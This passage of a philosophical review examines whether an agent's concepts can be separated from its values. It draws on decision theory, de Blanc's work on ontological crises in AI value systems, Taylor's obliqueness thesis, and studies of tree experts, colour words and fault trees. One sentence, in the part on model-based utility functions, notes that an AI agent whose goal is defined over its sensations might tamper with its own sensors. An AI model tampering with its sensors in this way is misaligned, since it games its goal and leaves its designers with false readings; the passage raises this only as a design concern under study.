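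But we still can't tell from this whether Maurice was choosing "staying at home" or something more specific. Mamou thinks he can give the same defence as before. Jeffrey's averages also make the value of a coarse concept depend on the agent's beliefs. If the cook learned that only one mushroom in ten was poisonous, serving an unsorted one would be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 to her, although her attitude to poison would be the same.

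### What can move an agent

Franz Dietrich and Christian List make the agent's concepts an explicit part of the theory. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, start with the properties that motivate an agent, which they call motivating reasons. Two conditions govern how these reasons produce preferences:

1. If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.
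2. If the agent acquires a new motivating reason that is true of neither option, its preference between them stays the same.

They prove that an agent meets both conditions if and only if a single ranking of combinations of reasons, which they call a weighing relation, explains the agent's preferences no matter which reasons motivate it.

In one of their examples, a citizen comparing health care policies may care about whether a policy covers everyone and whether it is cheap for her. She ranks having both reasons first, universal care alone second, cheapness alone third and neither last. If both reasons motivate her, she prefers an expensive policy that covers everyone to a cheap one that doesn't. If only cheapness motivates her, she prefers the cheap one. Her preference reverses even though she still weighs the two reasons the same way.

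The model could also explain Maurice's choices without splitting "home". Dietrich and List note that an agent's preferences can form a cycle if different reasons motivate him when he compares different pairs of options. Perhaps Maurice thinks about boredom when he compares home with Rome, fear when he compares Rome with the mountains, and cowardice when he compares the mountains with home. But someone who thinks he should have considered all three reasons every time would be judging which reasons ought to motivate him, much as Broome does.

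Someone who doesn't distinguish an even number of grains of sand from an odd number can't prefer one to the other. Dietrich and List accept that an agent probably needs to distinguish a property before it can motivate them, but they suspect that this isn't enough. The agent may also have to have the property in mind when choosing, or understand what it is like. A minister, for example, may not understand what war is like.

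If the dyer sorts mushrooms only by dye, then by the first condition he is indifferent between giving his neighbour a safe plain mushroom from his leftovers and a poisonous plain one. He may be very fond of her, and if somebody taught him to recognise poison, he might put her safety above everything else, but his current ranking of mushrooms doesn't reflect this.

The weighing relation supports the separation view in one respect. The cook and the poisoner are both motivated by the fact that a mushroom is poisonous, but they weigh it in opposite directions. The relation also lets us say that the dyer values his neighbour's life before he tracks poison. But it ranks combinations of reasons, and each reason is a way of dividing up the options. So somebody must specify the possible reasons before the dyer's values can include any ranking of them.

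### When a new model replaces the old one

The agents discussed so far could already describe the differences they had to choose among. An agent may also learn that the world doesn't contain the things its values were about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine that understands the world in terms of classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer use its old goal to determine which states of the new model are better.

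De Blanc's solution is to translate the new states into the old ones. The translation gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, then

value of new state s = the sum, over old states o, of φ(o given s) × U(o).

Suppose the cook's old model has two states, with utility 4 for serving a safe mushroom and −12 for serving a poisonous one. She then learns about the common ink cap, which makes people ill only if they also drink alcohol. Her new model has three states: harmless, harmful and harmful with alcohol. The first two translate easily. If she translates the third as "poisonous" with weight p and "safe" with weight 1 − p, serving an ink cap is worth

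4(1 − p) − 12p = 4 − 16p.

With p at 0.5, this is −4 and she throws the ink caps away. With p at 0.2, it is 0.8 and she serves them. Her decision changes when p is 0.25.

But p measures how well "harmful with alcohol" matches what she used to call "poisonous", not the chance that a guest will drink, which she could find out by asking. De Blanc chooses the translation by comparing the structure of the two models. He wants their predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations to match as closely as possible when either model is translated into the other. The states' names and values don't affect the choice.

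De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for a good translation from random starting points, and the best result in ten runs matched the old right-hand end with the new one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as one would expect. The program divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now get full value for the second position and about half for the third, although its original goal did not include partial success.

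De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also weighs predictions without regard to what the agent's goal was for. If ink caps look, grow and keep like safe mushrooms, a translation based on those similarities might class them as mostly safe, even if the cook's guests drink wine every evening. The cook would reject that translation. She avoided poison because she cared about her guests, so she can ignore p and ask who is drinking. De Blanc's agent can't do this because it has only its utility function over the old states. The cook would have a similar problem if she had to say how bad it is for a guest to go on breathing but never wake up.

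Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its sensors don't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually want an agent to change the world, and its sensations are only a stand-in for that. An agent with such a goal might also tamper with its own sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes giving the agent a description of the things it should care about and having it look for whatever fits that description in the model it learns. The agent can then learn its model from experience, but the designers need concepts to write the description and have to make some assumptions about the environment. If two things in the learned model fit the description equally well, the designers face the same problem as in the ink cap example.

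### When new possibilities appear

An agent can sometimes keep its old model and add something that had never occurred to it. Decision theorists call this awareness growth. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover it, because an agent can conditionalise only on a proposition to which it has already given a probability.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In their theory, its attitudes to the old outcomes stay the same too. Suppose the cook knows of only two kinds of mushroom in her wood, field mushrooms and death caps, and gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. She then hears of webcaps and gives them 0.1. Under the rule, she should divide the remaining 0.9 between the other two in the same ratio of four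 to one, giving 0.72 to field mushrooms and 0.18 to death caps.

If this rule worked in general, the separation view would have a good account of how concepts can change while everything else stays the same. The philosopher Anna Mahtani has an objection that bears on the choice of concepts. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents and shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep the ratio between the probabilities of "the landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing", you must change the ratio between those of "the landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing". Until now, "Bob" and "a tenant" covered the same possibilities, so the old probabilities don't determine which ratio to keep.

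The cook has the same problem, since "death cap" and "poisonous" covered the same mushrooms in her old model.

| | Field mushroom | Death cap | Webcap | Worth of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| Keeping field mushroom : death cap | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.48 |
| Keeping safe : poisonous | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If her old belief was about death caps, webcaps are an extra danger and she should stop serving unsorted mushrooms. If it was about poison in general, webcaps are one form of a danger she had already allowed for, and she can carry on. Her payoffs and old probabilities are the same in both cases, so what she should do depends on which concept she was using, even though both concepts sorted every mushroom she knew of in the same way.

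Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. "Just good friends" now seems more likely relative to "an affair" than it did before, but the rule would require you to keep the old ratio.

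Steele and Stefánsson think the rule is reasonable when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. But they argue that when awareness grows, the boundary between an agent's old commitments and its new ones blurs, so there is no general way to say what it would mean to change as little as possible. Their argument is about beliefs, but at least in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's values over coarse concepts are averages that depend on its beliefs, so the same problem applies to those values.

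### The obliqueness thesis

Many people who write about artificial intelligence accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky also stated a stronger version, that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued against the stronger version. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents would come to share the same goals as they became more intelligent. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into values that stay fixed as they learn and beliefs that converge.

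One of Taylor's arguments is about ontological change. It is most natural to state a utility function in terms of some set of things. More intelligent agents tend to replace their set with a more realistic one, so what they can naturally value changes as they learn. Paperclips are a useful category for creatures about as intelligent as we are, but a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics might find them an odd thing to want. Taylor doesn't think anyone has found a satisfactory way to translate old values into the new terms, and she mentions de Blanc's approach as one that falls short. Translation would be easy if the new model only added detail to the old one, but relativity does more than add detail to Newton's physics, so a translation has to distort one to fit the other.

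A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that the problem has no solution, since someone may yet find a general method for translating between any two ontologies. Taylor answered that one could measure how much each translation distorts the old model and choose the one that distorts it least. But someone has to choose the measure, and she thinks that choice looks more like a preference than something rationality could settle. De Blanc's method faces this problem, because the cook could ask why it should weigh predictions about how ink caps grow as heavily as predictions about her guests.

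Another commenter thought the weaker thesis survives, that for any coherent set of values over a realistic ontology, there should be some path of learning that leads an arbitrarily intelligent agent to have them. Taylor's argument doesn't rule this out, and she directs it mainly at the stronger version. A third asked why an agent's goals should have to be tractable for it, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor said she had in mind cases like animals that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty. The commenter accepted this as a point about understanding a goal rather than achieving it. Dietrich and List agree with her on this point, that an agent can't value what it has no way to represent.

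She also argues that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, so that it acts the same way. The cook in the earlier example thinks half the mushrooms are poisonous, and gets 4 for serving a safe one and −12 for serving a poisonous one. A gloomier cook who thinks three-quarters are poisonous, but whose payoffs are 8 and −8, would make the same choice.

- First cook: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −4
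- Gloomy cook: 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 8 = −4

Both cooks throw the mushrooms away. Suppose they then notice a smell that is three times as common among safe mushrooms as among poisonous ones. The first cook's probability of poison falls to 0.25 and the gloomy cook's to 0.5, and serving now has an expected payoff of 0 for both. They will keep agreeing on what to do whatever they learn, because the difference in their payoffs exactly offsets the difference in their starting beliefs. Nobody could tell from what they serve that the first cook is more afraid of poison and the gloomy cook thinks it more likely.

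We could try to tell them apart by offering each a bet that pays a coin if the mushroom is poisonous. This works only if a coin is worth as much to each of them when the mushroom is poisonous as when it is safe. Leonard Savage's standard version of decision theory assumes something like this. Mamou explains that it treats the desirability of an outcome as independent of the state in which it occurs. But to use the assumption, we have to know that winning a coin is the same outcome in both states. A cook who thinks it ghoulish to profit from a poisonous mushroom could say that these are two different outcomes, as Maurice did about staying at home. So the line between what someone believes and what she wants depends on which outcomes we count as the same, and we can't settle that from behaviour alone either.

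Taylor thinks this argument is weaker than some of her others. Both cooks use the same distinction between poisonous and safe, and each may know which of her attitudes are beliefs. The argument is more of a problem for outsiders who want to infer an agent's values from its choices than for the agent.

### What the separation view can keep

Once an agent has a list of outcomes and a model of how they come about, it can generally change what it wants without changing the list, as the cook and the poisoner still show. Neither Maurice nor the ink cap gives any reason to think that listing an outcome means approving or disapproving of it. To separate the two ways of staying at home, Maurice needs to think only that cowardice matters, and a man who admired cowards could make the same distinction and reverse the numbers.

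Defenders can therefore fall back on Weber's idea of value-relevance and say that an agent lists the differences that bear on what it cares about. Dreier's reply to Broome is a version of this. But anyone who accepts this reply has to let Herb buy his shares as he likes, and can no longer call people inconsistent merely because of what they choose. Calling Herb irrational requires following Broome and judging which differences it is rational to care about. That judgement is stronger than Weber's because it concerns what Herb has reason to value, not just what he does value.

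The view can also hold through many changes of concept. If an agent drew a boundary to serve some further goal, it can redraw the boundary when its model changes and check the result against that goal, as the cook did when she asked which guests were drinking. But this works only if the goal is still clear in the new model. If the old concept was itself part of the goal, as with "true happiness", the agent has no further goal to check against, so when it decides what the concept covers in the new model, it also decides what to want.

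## Whether agents with different values end up with the same concepts

Agents with different goals should still end up with the same concepts if the world mostly determines which concepts they form, and with different concepts if their goals mostly do. Researchers have looked for both patterns in simulated evolution, people and artificial neural networks.

The cook and the poisoner want opposite things, and both track poison only because their payoffs depend on the same fact. Agreement is better evidence of the world's influence on concepts when the agents' payoffs depend on different facts, as the cook's and the dyer's do. People everywhere need to eat, avoid illness and raise children, so their agreement about plants or colours may be weaker evidence, like the agreement between the cook and the poisoner.

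### Categories that follow payoffs

In *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (2014), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor uses signalling games to ask how closely animals' categories should match the things around them. In the version she uses, which Gerhard Jäger introduced in 2007, a sender observes the state of the world and sends one of a few signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, which is highest when the act fits the state exactly and falls as the fit gets worse. The two players can also represent two stages within one animal, with the signal standing for whatever comes between sensing and acting.

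If there are more states than signals, the sender has to group some states together. If the state is one of Davis's numbers from 1 to 8 and the payoff falls with the squared error of the receiver's guess, players with two signals do best to use one for 1 to 4 and the other for 5 to 8. Jäger showed that groupings like this, which match each state with the nearest act, are stable under a standard model of natural selection. Later work found that evolution can settle on other groupings, though this seems less likely when there are many states.

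These groups have no gaps, so if 1 and 3 belong to one, 2 does too. O'Connor points out that "distance" in this game only summarises payoffs, so the lack of gaps doesn't show that evolution will group things that really resemble each other. Two very different states count as the same if each act has the same payoff in both. If the players had to arrange dancers in pairs, 3 would be closer to 7 than to 4, and the players would do best with signals for odd and even.

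So categories in these games match the structure of the world only as far as payoffs do. Payoffs often match it fairly well. For example, a vervet monkey should react to a leopard 20 feet away just as it would to one 21 feet away. But if the same escape also works against human hunters, the monkey has no reason to tell hunters from leopards. O'Connor sees a similar pattern in human colour vision. Surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look alike to us, but so do some that reflect it quite differently.

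A later paper, *Games and Kinds* (O'Connor 2019), applies this to the view that our words should pick out clusters of properties like Boyd's. If an action succeeds because of something other than the cluster, we shouldn't expect our words to track the cluster. For example, the cook's word "poisonous" covers both death caps and webcaps because she should throw both away.

O'Connor also argues that words can respect the structure of properties and still be conventional. Suppose two villages each divide the year into two seasons of six consecutive months, and any such division would serve them equally well. There are six ways to do this, so the villages may end up with different seasons even if they have the same climate and goals. Disagreement about concepts therefore doesn't by itself show a difference in values.

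### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go further than O'Connor. They think natural selection favours perceptions that guide action and hide what the world is like, much as the icons on a computer screen hide its circuits. To support this, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compare two strategies for choosing between options. A "Truth" organism works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, and picks the option whose most probable cause is worth most. A "Fitness-only" organism averages the worth of all the possible causes of each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average.

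In their example, there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, and two sensations that any of them can cause.

| | Chance of food worth 20 | Chance of food worth 4 | Chance of food worth 3 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensation | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second sensation | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The Truth organism takes the first sensation to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only organism chooses the second and gets 6.6. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, over all possible fitness functions and starting probabilities, Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensations. This lower bound is a third for four sensations and about 98 per cent for a hundred.

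The Truth organism loses because it ignores everything except its best guess, not because it represents the world accurately. When one mushroom in ten was poisonous, a cook who reasoned this way would have served every unsorted mushroom as safe and, on her payoffs at the time, lost 1.1 per mushroom. The Fitness-only organism also needs accurate probabilities, since it has to average over them. Both organisms in the theorem also have the same sensations, so the theorem compares two ways of using one set of categories rather than two different sets.

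The probability in the theorem also covers every possible fitness function, including those that vary erratically, with no relation to the world's structure. O'Connor's criticism of Hoffman's earlier work applies here. She argues that the conclusion that our categories probably don't match the world rests on an unwarranted assumption that payoffs have little to do with the world's structure.

### One set of categories for many goals

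Hoffman's group also ran simulations in which the categories themselves evolved, and categories tuned to payoffs nearly always displaced accurate ones. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that the agents in these simulations had only one goal. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it could treat very salty pools and fresh ones as the same. But if the best larvae to eat live in fresh water, a hungry frog needs to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

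In one set of simulations, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and an agent sees each amount as either red or green. One possible set of payoffs, from the smallest amount to the largest, is 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0. An agent that sees the five middle amounts as green and the rest as red can expect an average payoff of 17.6 from green and 4 from red, so its colours are very useful. An agent that sees the six smallest amounts as red and the rest as green can expect 11 from red and 9.2 from green, so its colours hardly help.

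Now suppose the agents sometimes have another goal, for which the smallest amount pays 11, the next pays 10, and so on down to 1. The first agent can expect 6 from either colour, so its colours have become useless. The second agent can expect 8.5 from red and 3 from green. (Berke and colleagues left steadily falling payoffs like these out of their simulations, because they favour accurate categories too easily.)

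An agent's colours counted as accurate if a single cut separated the reds from the greens. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents with random colours, about 99 per cent of them inaccurate. The agents made 100 choices in each generation, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring. An agent always knew its current goal and could change its choices to suit that goal, but couldn't change its colours. After 1,500 generations, accurate colours were the most common in 8 per cent of simulations with one goal, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

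Few animals have 2,000 goals, but the variety of the goals mattered as well as their number. In a second set of simulations, each agent had only two goals. Accurate colours won about 10 per cent of the time when the two sets of payoffs were almost identical, 91 per cent of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing goals, because at any moment the Fitness-only strategy does at least as well as the other strategy. That may be true, but it doesn't help an organism that has to use the same sensations for every goal and could have evolved different sensations. Berke and colleagues accept that their argument depends on perception staying the same across goals. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, the frog could have a separate set of inaccurate categories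 for each goal. Psychologists disagree about how far goals can change what people see.

The simulations also assume that similar amounts usually have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues think this must be true of anything worth perceiving, but it means the goals were already related to the world's structure. "Accurate" is a modest standard here, since an agent that can tell only whether there is a lot or a little of something still misses most of the facts about it.

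*Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* reaches a similar conclusion against Hoffman on different grounds. It argues that in a changing environment, information that seems useless can raise an organism's fitness up to a point, even if a rival that ignores it uses just as many bits.

A more exact result comes from a paper that has not yet been through peer review. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, considers an agent that has to estimate different things on different occasions but must always use the same categories. For any two states a and b, let

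σ²(a, b) = the average, over the agent's tasks, of (f(a) − f(b))²,

where f is whatever the task asks the agent to estimate. If σ² is zero, the agent can merge the two states at no cost. If it is greater than zero, merging them adds to the agent's expected error. With enough room, the best categories keep exactly the distinctions that the tasks require. Dalla Riva obtains Hoffman's result as the special case of a single task, and treats the simulations by Berke and colleagues as an example of the general one.

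This helps explain when agents with different goals will agree. Suppose the four kinds of mushroom are equally common, and nine in ten of one gatherer's questions are about poison and the rest about dye, while for a second gatherer the proportions are reversed. If they have room for four groups, they agree, because both should keep all four kinds separate, however rarely one of the questions comes up. If they have room for only two, they disagree. The first gatherer should track poison, which gives her an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, rather than dye, which gives her 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The errors are reversed for the second gatherer, who should track dye.

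When agents in these models converge, they converge only on the differences that matter to their goals. Neither gatherer, for example, needs to track whether a mushroom was picked on a Tuesday. Grimm and colleagues found much the same for planning, where each new task could rule out more of the simplified models an agent might use.

### How tree experts sort trees

People have far more than two goals and limited room for concepts, so we can't work out from theory alone how much their concepts should agree. In 1997 the psychologists Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers in the Chicago area to sort the names of local trees into groups. The participants knew the same trees but did different things with them.

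The taxonomists and the maintenance workers grouped the trees in fairly similar ways, with some differences because they weighted features of the trees' form differently. The landscapers grouped trees by what they were good for, such as planting along a street. We should expect this if goals select concepts, because everybody had the same trees to learn from.

The psychologists then tested how the experts reasoned from one tree to another, for instance about which trees would share an unfamiliar disease. The taxonomists and maintenance workers relied on the groups they had made, but the landscapers didn't. They apparently knew that trees that are good for streets may have little else in common. All three groups gave special weight to the genus, which is roughly the level of oaks and maples, in their reasoning.

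The landscapers therefore seem to have had two ways of sorting trees, one for their work and another for learning about trees in general. If the psychologists had looked only at the first task, they would have overestimated how much the experts' jobs had changed their concepts. The comparison is an imperfect test because nobody assigned these people to their jobs at random, and someone who already thought about trees in a certain way may have been more likely to become a taxonomist.

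People can also agree about which things fall under a concept and still disagree about its best examples. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each was. How average a tree was didn't explain either group's ratings, contrary to what many theories of concepts predict. Novices tended to favour familiar trees. Experts favoured tall trees and marked down weedy ones, though they still counted them as trees. The experts' ratings seem to have reflected an ideal of what a tree should be, so their values had affected how they thought about the category.

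Knowing more about a subject doesn't always bring people's categories closer to scientific ones. In 1989 Boster and Johnson reported that fishermen sorted ocean fish less like biologists than novices did. Novices had little to go on except how the fish looked, which is often a good guide to how they are related. The fishermen may also have been thinking about what they do with fish.

### Folk biology in different cultures

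López and colleagues (1997) asked students in Michigan and Itza' Maya farmers in Guatemala to sort the mammals of their own regions. Both groups' classifications corresponded well to the scientific one. Perhaps people who live so differently agree with each other and with biologists because they are all responding to divisions in nature.

Scott Atran, an anthropologist who worked on several of these comparisons, suggests another explanation. People in many cultures treat one level of classification as specially important, roughly the level of oaks, robins and trout, which he calls generic species. If this level were important only because of experience, people who know very little about plants and animals should rely on broader groups such as trees and birds. Atran, Estin and colleagues found that Americans leaned somewhat towards broader groups and the Maya somewhat towards narrower ones,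 but they consider these differences secondary. They think people everywhere tend to assume that each generic species has its own underlying nature, even when they can barely recognise the species, and that this tendency may be a product of evolution.

If they are right, people may agree about species partly because they have the same kind of mind. This explanation differs from the other two but may not be entirely independent of them. If our ancestors evolved the tendency because it helped them find food and avoid danger, then shared needs partly explain why we have it.

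The Maya and the students differed more when they drew conclusions from their classifications. Suppose one disease affects two similar species and another affects two very different ones. Students tended to say that the second disease was more likely to affect all mammals, because the two species were a better sample. The Maya often didn't. Culture may not explain this difference, because American tree experts didn't favour the more varied pair either when Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) gave them similar questions about trees. People who know a lot about living things may instead think about how a disease would spread.

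Researchers later tried to separate culture from expertise by comparing how American bird experts, American students and Itza' Maya sorted birds from North and Central America. The groups sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, but the American experts agreed more with the Maya than with the students. Knowledge of birds evidently affected how people classified them more than culture did. This favours the view that the world shapes people's concepts, though the experts and the Maya may also both have had more reason than the students to pay attention to birds.

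### Colour words

Researchers can measure differences in perception and need more precisely with colour. People can distinguish far more colours than any language has common words for, so speakers have to group them. Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) studied the colour words of English and 110 languages from small, mostly unindustrialised societies. They measured how many bits each vocabulary used to encode a colour and how accurately a listener could recover the colour from the word. Nearly every vocabulary was close to the best possible trade-off between the two, given which colours look similar to people.

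Much of the variation between languages came from how many bits they used to name colours. A language with a few broad colour words can be as efficient as one with many narrow words. This efficiency, together with the similar eyes of all the speakers, explains why unrelated languages often divide colours in similar ways. But it doesn't explain why some groups of speakers want more detail than others, or want it for different colours.

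Gibson and colleagues (2017) found evidence that a language's colour words depend partly on what its speakers need them for. In many languages, people can communicate warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than cool ones such as blue and green. In a large collection of photographs, the objects that people had picked out as the subject tended to be warm in colour and the backgrounds cool. People talk about objects more than backgrounds, so they need words for warm colours more. The researchers also studied the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, who use colour words less than English speakers do, possibly because industrial societies make many things that differ only in colour. A word for "blue" helps someone ask for one of two otherwise identical cups, but people can usually tell one wild fruit from another without mentioning its colour.

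Twomey and colleagues (2021) used the vocabularies of 130 languages to estimate how often speakers needed to refer to each colour. The estimated need for some colours was 30 times as great as for others. It would be circular to explain the vocabularies by needs inferred from them, but the estimates also fit some facts that can be established without the vocabularies. The colours in greatest demand tended to be those of conspicuous objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat, and some of the differences between languages matched differences in where their speakers lived and what grew there.

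Shared perception explains much of what colour vocabularies have in common, and local needs explain some of the differences. But if primates evolved their colour vision partly to find ripe fruit, as some biologists think, the similarities may also reflect older needs, even if people today don't all share those needs.

### Which obstacles people represent

Jobs, languages and climates take years to affect people, and they vary together. Experimenters can instead give people a goal for a few seconds and test what they represent. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked people to move a dot through a maze with several obstacles, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle or tested their memory of its location.

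Their model scores each simplified picture of the maze by the worth of the route someone would plan with it, minus a penalty for every obstacle it includes. An obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would lead to a worse route. People tended to be more aware of the obstacles that the model included, and to remember them better. Closeness to their path doesn't fully explain this, because some obstacles that mattered to the choice of route were well away from the route people took.

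This is close to the calculation the cook made when she chose between tracking poison and tracking dye. The experiment is good evidence that goals can quickly change which parts of a scene people keep in mind. But everyone in it already saw the obstacles as separate objects. Their goals influenced which obstacles they kept in mind, not how they divided the maze into objects. The world, or the way human vision works, may have more influence on that division.

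### Artificial neural networks

Artificial networks have no biological needs, so if they represent things alike, shared needs can't directly explain it. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which things are similar, although the overlap was small, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that the internal codes of different text models can be translated into one another without any matched examples, which suggests that the codes share a good deal of structure. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued that some measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected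 for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. This remaining agreement is roughly what Wentworth would expect if some concepts are natural, but the networks learn from pictures that people chose to take and sentences they chose to write, so they may inherit human interests from their data.

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, someone who observes its choices can work out an approximate model of how its environment changes. The model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer goals, whereas an agent that cares only about the next step need not have such a model. Two very capable agents in the same environment would therefore have to contain much of the same information, even if they wanted different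 things. But the proof starts from a fixed list of the environment's states and defines the range of goals in terms of those states. It shows that general agents must learn how the listed states lead to one another, but not that they would all have drawn up the same list.

### Telling the explanations apart

An ideal test would assign goals to agents at random, have them all learn from the same material, and then ask them questions unrelated to those goals. Random assignment would rule out agents choosing goals because of how they already thought. The unrelated questions would show whether the goals had changed the agents' concepts in general or only what they did in one task. If the agents still used the same concepts, shared goals would not explain the similarity, though a shared way of learning might.

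None of the human studies does all of this. Ho and colleagues controlled people's goals, but only for a moment. The study of tree experts included questions unrelated to landscaping, and the landscapers' answers to these are some of the best evidence that people with specialised goals can also keep a more general set of concepts. The comparison between Michigan and Guatemala is harder to interpret because the two groups differed in language, work and surroundings. Even when groups this different agree, they still obviously share the needs they have as human beings.

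The simulations come closest to the ideal, because the researchers chose every goal themselves. They suggest that agents will agree more if they have many varied goals, use one set of concepts for all of them, and have enough capacity. A human adult easily meets the first condition but only partly meets the other two. We might therefore expect people to agree about oaks and robins, which matter for many purposes, and to differ more over groupings that serve one line of work, such as street trees.

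Almost all of this evidence concerns what people do for a living or need to talk about, which is only part of what philosophers mean by values. A landscaper and a taxonomist may have the same moral views. To find out whether people with opposed moral views share a concept like *cruel*, researchers would have to ask them to sort new cases, such as the father who reads his daughter's diary aloud, and compare the results. Studies of trees and colours can't settle this, because people who disagree about cruelty have no physical object to examine together. If McDowell is right, they may not even be able to agree on a neutral description of the cases.

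## Whether tracking a concept has effects of its own

People's goals affect which concepts they use, but concepts may also affect what people believe and do. On the separation view, a concept has no effect until someone cares about what it refers to. One way to test this is to change the concepts people use while keeping the facts and their goals the same, and see whether anything else changes.

If tracking a concept does change something, there are three possible explanations. Someone may have reasoned badly, in which case better reasoning would remove the effect. Other people may have reacted to the categories. Or the effect may be built into the choice of concept, so that it would occur even if everyone reasoned perfectly and nobody reacted. Defenders of the separation view can blame bad reasoning on the agent rather than the concept, but the other two explanations are harder for them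 to answer.

### Dividing up the reasons a car won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people use diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. They later gave the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). One group of college students saw a diagram with six named reasons why a car might fail to start, plus "all other problems". Another group saw the same diagram with three of the named branches missing. Both groups were told that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, and then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

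| Cause of failure | Full diagram | Three branches missing |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The missing causes belong under "all other problems", so the second group should have put about 46.8 failures there, but they put only 14. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only a little better. They put 21.5 there, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1, though each group had fewer than 20 mechanics. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important.

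Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attribute the effect mainly to which causes come easily to mind, and partly to uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to. Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed a further explanation, that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They called the result partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided. In their studies the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

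The wording of a question alone can suggest a partition. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated, with 603 Americans, some experiments that Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. They asked half the participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked the rest how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The average answer was 32 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second. In a question about whether a job candidate would get an offer, a similar change of wording lowered the estimated chance from 60 to 48 per cent. It made no clear difference to answers about share prices, and most of the effects were smaller than in 2003.

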